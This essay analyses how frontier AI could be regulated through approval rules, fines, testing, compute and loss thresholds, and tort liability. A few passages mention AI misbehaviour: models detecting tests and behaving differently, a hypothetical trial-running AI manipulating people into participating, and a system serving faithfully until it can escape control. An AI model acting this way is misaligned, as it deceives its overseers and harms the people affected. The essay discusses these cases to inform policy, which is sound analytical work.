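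Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise "the Trump administration's current approach". No statute requires approval, so the phrase most likely refers to what happened in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order at the start of June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. OpenAI then showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, launched the model only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this bad news and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concludes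 that the episode formalised a practice of government approval.

OpenAI had agreed to the restriction, so the review was formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI agreed freely, because the administration had recently used export controls against its rival Anthropic, which OpenAI would have noticed. This is an inference about motive, though a reasonable one. Whatever its reason, OpenAI had a finished model and waited for the government's approval, which is roughly what a licence involves. But a licensing law would have to specify which tests a model must pass, how long officials may take and where a company can appeal, none of which an informal request settles.

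### How large must the fine be?

Evading a seven-week testing rule saves the developer in the running example about $56 million, after counting its higher expected loss from accidents. If the authorities catch half of those who evade, the fine has to exceed $112 million to deter evasion.

Several real maximum fines fall short of this. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, allows up to $1 million per violation. The EU's ceiling depends on the size of the company:

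| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of detection needed to make testing the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| EU, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| EU, turnover of $4 billion | $120 million | 47% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 9% |

The EU's maximum fine could thus deter a giant company but fail to deter a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model. An ordinary fine would also be lower than the maximum, because the Act requires the Commission to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. The chance of detection would then have to be higher to deter violations. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promises civil penalties under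 the SAFE AI Act but gives no amount.

Vague duties need larger fines. If a developer can argue in court that its tests met an "unreasonable risk" principle, and this cuts the chance of a penalty from 50% to 25%, the fine in the example must exceed $224 million. Better inspection lowers the fine needed, and at a 90% chance of detection, $62 million is enough.

Powers over release also help deter evasion. If the authorities make every developer they catch stop and run the missing seven weeks of tests before any accident has happened, evasion saves $56 million only for those who escape detection. A fine of just over $56 million, half the earlier figure, is then enough to deter it. A licensing law such as MONITOR goes further, because a company can hardly hide that it released a model without permission. It could still hide poor testing, which the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have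 a better chance of noticing than officials reading a report.

### Where testing rules fail

AI tests go out of date quickly. In November 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists answered 65% of them correctly, and GPT-4 answered 39%. Ten months later OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored specialists on the same benchmark. A law that used the specialists' score as its threshold for danger would have looked cautious when it was drafted, but within a year or so it would have flagged every leading model, whether or not any of them could help make a weapon. Officials would then have had to amend the law or ignore it.

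Supporters of independent verifiers see this as the main reason to avoid fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Verifiers can change their tests faster than a legislature can, but they still have to know which tests to adopt.

GPQA would also have been the wrong thing to measure, because passing a science exam is very different from growing a virus. A closer measure is whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. In January 2024 OpenAI reported an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. They answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat, some using only the internet and others using GPT-4 as well. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by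 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

An experiment like this is closer to what a regulator cares about, although the participants wrote answers and did no laboratory work. But it would be an unreliable legal test. If a rule forbade the release of models with a "statistically significant" effect, developers would benefit from recruiting few participants, because small studies rarely find significant effects. The regulator would therefore also have to set the study's size, which would bring it back to writing a detailed procedure.

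The same test can give very different results depending on how it is run. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, then gave models a debugger, a way to browse code, and room to reason and try again. On one group of tests, the top score rose from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00. A developer could get a low score by leaving out these tools, either deliberately or because it had not thought of them. The EU's Code therefore calls for a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, but that effort is hard to verify from a report. An outside tester who gets only the public version of a model may measure how often it refuses to help, but learn little about what it could do once an attacker has removed the refusals.

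It also matters who pays the testers, and there is good evidence for this from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a randomised experiment, the researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

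AI bills differ on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that would have to be built from nothing. The Gujarat result suggests that private testers can also work, provided the developer neither picks nor pays them.

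A product can also pass a test without meeting the standard the test is meant to enforce. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some AI models also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

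Sometimes a required test never happens, or nobody can tell whether it did. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and to publish the results. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in hiring decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell a violation from an exemption. This problem should be smaller under a testing law for frontier developers, who are few and conspicuous, as long as the law does not let them decide which of their models it covers.

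Nearly all of these weaknesses are worse when the regulator lacks expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal to require assessment before release, which would depend on CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The requirement could be enforced only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, which describes the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, gives a figure of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. If five developers each released four major models a year, that would be at most $5 million a release,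 because the draft also required the centre to write guidelines and license verifiers.

### Do the largest companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers its regulator to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A testing rule could have this effect in AI. Testing that costs $70 million is a modest expense for the largest developers but could put a start-up out of business. Some of the largest developers have asked for strict rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023.

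Lawmakers' partial answer is to exempt small companies. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the July bill, the duties varied with a developer's size. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focused on a handful of companies. Exempting small companies protects start-ups from the cost of testing, but it also lets a small company's dangerous model go untested.

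Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. The clearest recent case is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back from the government's existing legal powers.

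In the running example, an accident does $2 billion of harm, well over the threshold, but the untested model has only a 10% chance of causing one. If a court decided that this was not an "imminent" risk, the government would have to allow a release that imposes $180 million of expected harm on outsiders. The rule on payment would not have stopped the trouble in Gujarat, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope that the client will hire it again.

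Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft contained proposals the company had been advocating since June. But within days of the leak, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Publicity helped here only because somebody leaked the text.

Excluding developers from the drafting would be a poor remedy, since they know the most about their models, and a rule written without them would probably test for the wrong things. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies ask only that the government set the standards, while developers may supply information. That demand is reasonable, and it again requires a regulator with enough expertise to tell when the advice is self-serving. The objection also applies to other instruments, since companies can lobby just as hard over the rate of a tax or a cap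 on liability.

The risk of regulatory capture does affect the choice between principles and rules. A written procedure is public, so critics can see what it leaves out. A principle gets its meaning from dealings between the regulator and a few companies, and because many of those dealings are private, the regulator can relax its interpretation without outsiders noticing. Regulators who start with principles could reduce the risk of this happening by publishing each decision on whether a developer's tests were adequate, with reasons. Regulators who write rules early have a different problem, because the only procedures they can copy are the ones leading developers already use. Published decisions would give them a better source for later rules than the companies' own manuals.

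## Do compute thresholds pick out the models that need regulating?

A law that orders developers to test their models needs a trigger, a condition that determines which models the law covers. Thousands of companies, universities and hobbyists train AI models, and most of those models do things like sort photographs or forecast demand for spare parts. Ideally, the law would cover the models that could cause a disaster, but nobody knows which models those are until someone has tested them, and the trigger has to determine who must test.

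Since 2023, lawmakers deciding which models to regulate have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. Large runs are also expensive. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 of these chips for about three months. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $140 million. Few organisations can pay this, so a high threshold exempts hobbyists and leaves the regulator with a short list of companies.

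### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law.

| | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
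|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then the evaluation, risk-reduction and incident-reporting duties for models with systemic risk |
| California (SB 53) | 10^26 operations | A public transparency report on each new model; with revenue above $500 million, also a published framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 10^26 operations | For large developers, a published safety plan and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

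The EU's threshold is a presumption. A developer above it may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a model below it based on factors such as test results and number of business users. California's definition is stricter about timing, covering anyone who has trained a model above the threshold or begun to, according to the National Law Review. But the duties are light. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

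The laws also differ in which computing they count. California adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward on tasks such as writing code) or other substantial changes. The EU also counts computing used to generate artificial training data. A developer that uses 6 × 10^24 operations for training and 5 × 10^24 to produce the data therefore exceeds the EU's threshold, although neither amount would alone. Neither law counts the computing a model uses after release, when it may work on a single problem for hours.

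### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using training compute to identify which models need regulating. They rely on scaling laws, the finding that language models predict text better, at a predictable rate, as developers increase compute, data and model size. More compute tends to make models more capable, and more capable models tend to have more ways to do harm. They add that regulators can measure compute early, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and developers can't easily reduce it without getting a weaker model.

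They recommended using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but advised against using it to decide which precautions a developer must take. They wanted that decision to be based on other evidence, above all tests of what the model can do.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Hooker then headed the research lab at Cohere, a company that builds comparatively small models. Small models kept overtaking older large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), easily outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. Developers could also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools. Hooker doubted that any fixed threshold would remain appropriate, and suggested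 adjusting thresholds to the models released each year and combining them with other measures of risk.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar view that September when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

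Most people at the time expected compute thresholds to eventually cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, pointed out that better chips and continued investment could push more models over the threshold. The legislature had anticipated this and ordered a yearly review of the law's definitions.

### Frontier models below the threshold

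Developers rarely reveal how much computing they use, so for two years the debate relied on outsiders' estimates. Then, in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning, so they are comparable to California's total.

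A threshold meant to identify the most capable models thus misses some of them. Under SB 53, a developer needn't publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, even if businesses use it every day and it outperforms every model that crossed the threshold a year earlier. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but this part of the law would let a less careful company withhold them.

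Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, so the largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. If so, California's threshold still identifies Anthropic as a frontier developer but misses many of its frontier models.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check a model's training compute. Nesov, who estimates training compute from chip supplies and prices, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan writes that public estimates have typically been too high. A regulator with access to cloud providers' records would make better estimates, but one relying on public information could easily have placed these models on the wrong side of the threshold.

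These models could stay below the threshold because algorithmic efficiency, the ability a developer gets from each operation, is rising. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 / 6^T after T years for the same ability. The costs below use the chip price given above and assume it does not fall.

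| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.6 million |

At this rate, a model that just reaches California's threshold today will have an equally capable successor below the EU's threshold within about 15 months. Some companies have moved faster. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI start-up Magic, reports that the company matched the base version of V4 Pro, a leading open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, using about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. That is about a fiftieth of what V4 Pro's base version needed and roughly half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much computing, for about $4 million, and it outperformed every public open base model at predicting text. This larger run still used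 only about a sixth of the EU's threshold.

A lower threshold risks covering too many companies. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, set the threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks has a point, because at $2 per chip-hour a run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. The same threshold can cover start-ups that train weak models inefficiently while missing a company that trains a stronger model with less compute.

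How a compute threshold should change depends on what lawmakers want it to identify. If they worry about a particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus, the threshold has to fall sixfold a year, because developers need less and less computing to produce that ability. If they worry about unfamiliar abilities that appear first in the most advanced models, the threshold should follow the amount of computing the leading developers use, which may rise or fall. A threshold fixed in a statute does neither. California's yearly review could correct this, but the first report isn't due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

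### Measuring the model instead of the computing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are identical.

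*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most seemingly separate progress in AI comes from one process, training better predictors of text. If so, the loss measures that progress however a developer achieved it. A sixfold gain in efficiency makes a compute threshold six times too generous, but it also lowers the loss. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

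Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would cross Pachocki's window in under seven weeks.

Kaplan welcomed the publication and raised three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives Anthropic's internal scores for the overall capability of several OpenAI models. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column, gives the losses of those models.

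| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A regulator tracking only loss over that period would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress.

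Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the number by training in ways that raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but might struggle with subtler tricks, or with an honest developer that trains its models to predict several tokens at a time and so has no comparable loss.

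Comparisons between companies can also be wrong even if no one cheats. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another divides it into 1,800 with an average of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,170, so they predict the passage equally well. But only the second would fall below a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character of the same text removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts.

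The remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan has a commercial interest in this argument, because a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than OpenAI's. But the capability scores support the main objection, and Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not reflect advances outside pretraining.

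Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, preferably alongside other measures, because a flawed shared standard can improve over time. This is reasonable for companies that have agreed to slow down together. But a legal trigger has to work on a company that would rather not be covered, so it matters more how easily the company can manipulate the measure.

### Tests, budgets and companies

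The most direct trigger would be a model's ability. Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are much closer to what a regulator cares about than a count of operations, but they have the weaknesses of testing described earlier, including the large difference that tools and effort make to a score. They also can't be taken until the model has been trained. And a developer that must test every model to learn whether a testing law applies to it is already subject to a testing requirement.

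California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the Department of Technology must weigh when it reviews the definitions. The list favours triggers that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training or deploying a model. Compute does reasonably well on all three counts, which helps explain why compute thresholds have lasted. Loss and capability tests do worse because both need a trained model and neither is simple.

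A budget is also easy to know in advance. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Accountants can check dollars more easily than computing operations. But a dollar limit for each model drifts like a compute threshold, because greater efficiency also lowers the cost. Magic's $4 million run already falls below Michigan's $5 million limit per model.

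Total research spending is steadier, because a company that learns to train the same model for a sixth of the price usually spends the savings on more experiments. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, uses this fact. It applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting both computing and staff, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill then limits how the company uses its models and computing for research, whichever model is involved. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support the bill.

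A company-based trigger also suits the way developers now work. They release several models a year, build new ones from old ones, and use their strongest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Duties such as protecting whistleblowers, securing a model against theft and keeping a safety plan up to date concern the whole organisation, so it makes little sense to apply them model by model.

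The main weakness of size thresholds is that size is a poor guide to danger. A small company can fine-tune a powerful open model for little money, and may pose a greater risk than a large company that tests carefully. Revenue thresholds such as California's $500 million exempt the companies least able to compensate victims, which is the judgment-proof problem again. California's government now seems ready to drop the size threshold for its most basic duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

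| Trigger | When the figure is available | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models; ability gained by running longer after release | Make the training run slightly smaller |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining, with a forecast earlier | Gains from reinforcement learning | Worsen the loss without weakening the model |
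| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that nobody tests for | Test half-heartedly |
| Spending on one model | Before training | Cheap, capable models | Book some costs elsewhere |
| A company's research spending | Once a year | Small developers with dangerous models | Label research as product work |

### What a rough trigger can support

How much the errors matter depends on what the threshold requires of developers. Suppose the developer in the running example plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and crossing 10^26 obliges it to test for 7.2 weeks, at a net cost of about $58 million. It can avoid the duty by cutting the run to 0.99 × 10^26. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, about three weeks of progress make up for the lost computing. The developer then saves $58 million, and outsiders bear $180 million in expected harm instead of about $52 million. If crossing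 the threshold only meant sending the government a form that costs $100,000 to prepare, hardly any developer would alter a training run to avoid it.

Covering too many models can also be costly. Suppose a threshold covers twenty models, of which four are as dangerous as the one in the example and sixteen are harmless. Making all twenty developers test for 7.2 weeks costs $1.44 billion but prevents only about $570 million in expected harm. If the threshold instead triggers only registration and a one-week check that identifies the four dangerous models, the checks cost $200 million and full testing of the four costs another $288 million. The net gain is then about $80 million. Cheaper checks would increase this gain, while checks that missed one of the four would cut it to about $12 million.

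Compute thresholds can support duties that are cheap to meet and useful to the regulator even when they cover the wrong model. These include registering a large training run, reporting serious incidents, publishing a safety plan and giving officials the information they need to decide whether to investigate further. Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use thresholds as an initial filter has held up well for these purposes, and Hooker's warning about fixed numbers has also proved right. A regulator also needs the power to add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission can, because officials may never look closely at a model that isn't registered.

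Approval before release and outright prohibition need a better test than a compute threshold. If a government had required approval above 10^26 operations, some of the most capable Claude models of 2026 could have gone on sale without it, while an inefficient developer with a weaker model waited for permission. A ban above the threshold would have the same gap, and would push every developer towards the efficient methods that make the threshold irrelevant. Officials can still use compute figures to decide which developers to examine, but the decision to block a model should rest on evidence about what that model can do.

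International agreements are a harder case, because governments that don't trust one another may be able to check little except large clusters of chips. backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for such agreements, since a secret project could now build a strong model with less hardware than the plans for them were based on. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, an equally strong model would still need about 10^26 operations. On those guesses, a secret project would need a large cluster today, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would need a cluster only a sixth the size twelve months later.

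## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risks they create?

Testing rules and compute thresholds work only if officials can tell in advance which models are dangerous. Liability doesn't require this, but how careful it makes a developer depends on what victims must prove and whether the developer could pay damages.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property. Most accident claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting has to pay, but a careful driver who hits one because a tyre bursts usually does not.

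In the running example, suppose a court regards 7.2 weeks of testing as reasonable care. A developer that tests for less must compensate everyone harmed by an accident, so its testing and expected losses come to at least $129 million. A developer that tests for 7.2 weeks owes outsiders nothing and expects to lose about $78 million. The developer therefore chooses to test for exactly 7.2 weeks.

A court is unlikely to arrive at that number. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts consider only narrow questions in negligence cases. After a road accident, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a developer that ran the industry's usual tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. If the usual testing lasts two weeks,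 the developer in the example tests for two weeks. The chance of an accident is still 7%, and outsiders bear $127 million of expected harm with no claim against anyone.

Under product liability, someone injured by a bottle that exploded because the factory made it badly does not have to show that the maker was careless. If the fault lies in the design, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is much like the inquiry in a negligence case. Most complaints about an AI model concern its design, and the law is still unsettled on when software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes Garcia v. Character.AI, in which the court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that a family blamed for a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

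If victims can prove a defect in only half of all cases, the developer in the example expects an accident to cost it its own $200 million plus half of the remaining $1.8 billion. That is $1.1 billion, so it tests for 3.7 weeks.

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. The developer would then face the full $2 billion and, unless it underestimated the risk, would test for 7.2 weeks, and no court would need to know that number.

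Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a model would earn $90 million. Under a perfect negligence rule, the developer spends $78 million, keeps $12 million and releases the model, leaving outsiders with $52 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the release would cost the developer $129 million, so it drops the project. That is the right result if the model's total value to everyone is $90 million, but not if the model would bring society $1 billion in benefits and the developer could charge for only a small part of them. Weil replies that developers and their customers will carry on at much the same pace as long as the benefits outweigh the risks, but this is true only if developers can collect most of the benefits as revenue, which competition between them makes doubtful.

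### When the developer cannot pay

A developer worth $500 million is judgment-proof against a $2 billion accident because it could pay only a quarter of the damages. In the running example it takes no care, although one might expect it to take about a quarter as much as a developer that could pay in full.

The first week of testing costs $10 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to about 8.4%. That saves a developer with $2 billion at stake about $32 million in expected losses, but saves a developer with $500 million at stake only about $8 million. Later weeks save even less, so the second developer would lose money on any amount of testing.

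More generally, a developer that would lose L million dollars in an accident tests for 4 × log₂(L / 577) weeks, and does not test at all if L is below 577.

| What the developer could lose | Weeks of testing under strict liability |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 0 |
| $577 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | 3.2 |
| $1.5 billion | 5.5 |
| $2 billion or more | 7.2 |

The cut-off is sharp partly because of the assumption that every week costs the same. A real developer would probably run a few cheap checks whatever its wealth.

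A negligence rule can induce more testing than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer worth $1 billion tests for only 3.2 weeks, at a total expected cost of $89 million. If a negligence rule requires 7.2 weeks, the developer complies, because it then avoids liability at a total cost of $78 million. A developer worth $500 million still doesn't comply, because releasing the model untested costs it only $50 million in expected losses.

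The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay for a $2 billion accident, but not for a far larger disaster. American agencies value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would do at least $10 trillion of harm, more than any AI developer could pay.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the fact that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. It proposes to collect for them early, through punitive damages, which are sums that a court awards on top of compensation. The proposal has four steps:

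1. Courts or legislators make developers strictly liable for harm from frontier models.
2. A model does harm that the developer can pay for, in a way that suggests it could have gone much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue.
3. The court estimates how much uninsurable risk the developer created by releasing such a model.
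4. The court adds a share of that risk to the victims' compensation.

An accident would cost the developer worth $500 million $200 million of its own, leaving $300 million for victims and $1.5 billion of harm uncompensated. Suppose that the flaws behind such accidents also cause ten near misses for every accident, each doing $10 million of harm. If courts add $150 million to the damages for each near miss, the developer expects to pay the missing $1.5 billion through those ten cases. It then has roughly $2 billion at stake for each expected accident and tests for 7.2 weeks, provided that testing prevents near misses as effectively as accidents.

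The proposal works only if near misses are common. With two per accident, each award would have to be $750 million, more than the developer has. According to Weil, with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten they can cover only ten times that amount. If a developer and its insurers could pay $10 billion, 1,000 warning shots would be just enough to cover the $10 trillion disaster, while ten would cover 1% of it.

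### Objections to the proposal

Even under strict liability, victims must prove that a particular model caused the harm. This is easier after a near miss than after a catastrophe, because the records and the courts still exist. Estimating how bad things could have been is much harder. If one expert testifies that there are ten near misses per accident and another says 1,000, the award in the example is either $150 million or $1.5 million. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods and wants AI safety researchers to develop them.

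Another difficulty is that the most dangerous systems might give no warning. Weil notes that a system more aware of its situation than the one in the drug trial might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape their control. Developers could also suppress warnings with a cheap filter that stops small, embarrassing incidents, which would save them money without reducing the chance of disaster. In a reply under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil answers that the award should depend heavily on elasticity, or how closely the small harm and the large risk move together. Elasticity is zero for incidents that the filter can remove without affecting the danger, so courts would add little to the award for them. This answer is sound in theory, but courts would have to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured.

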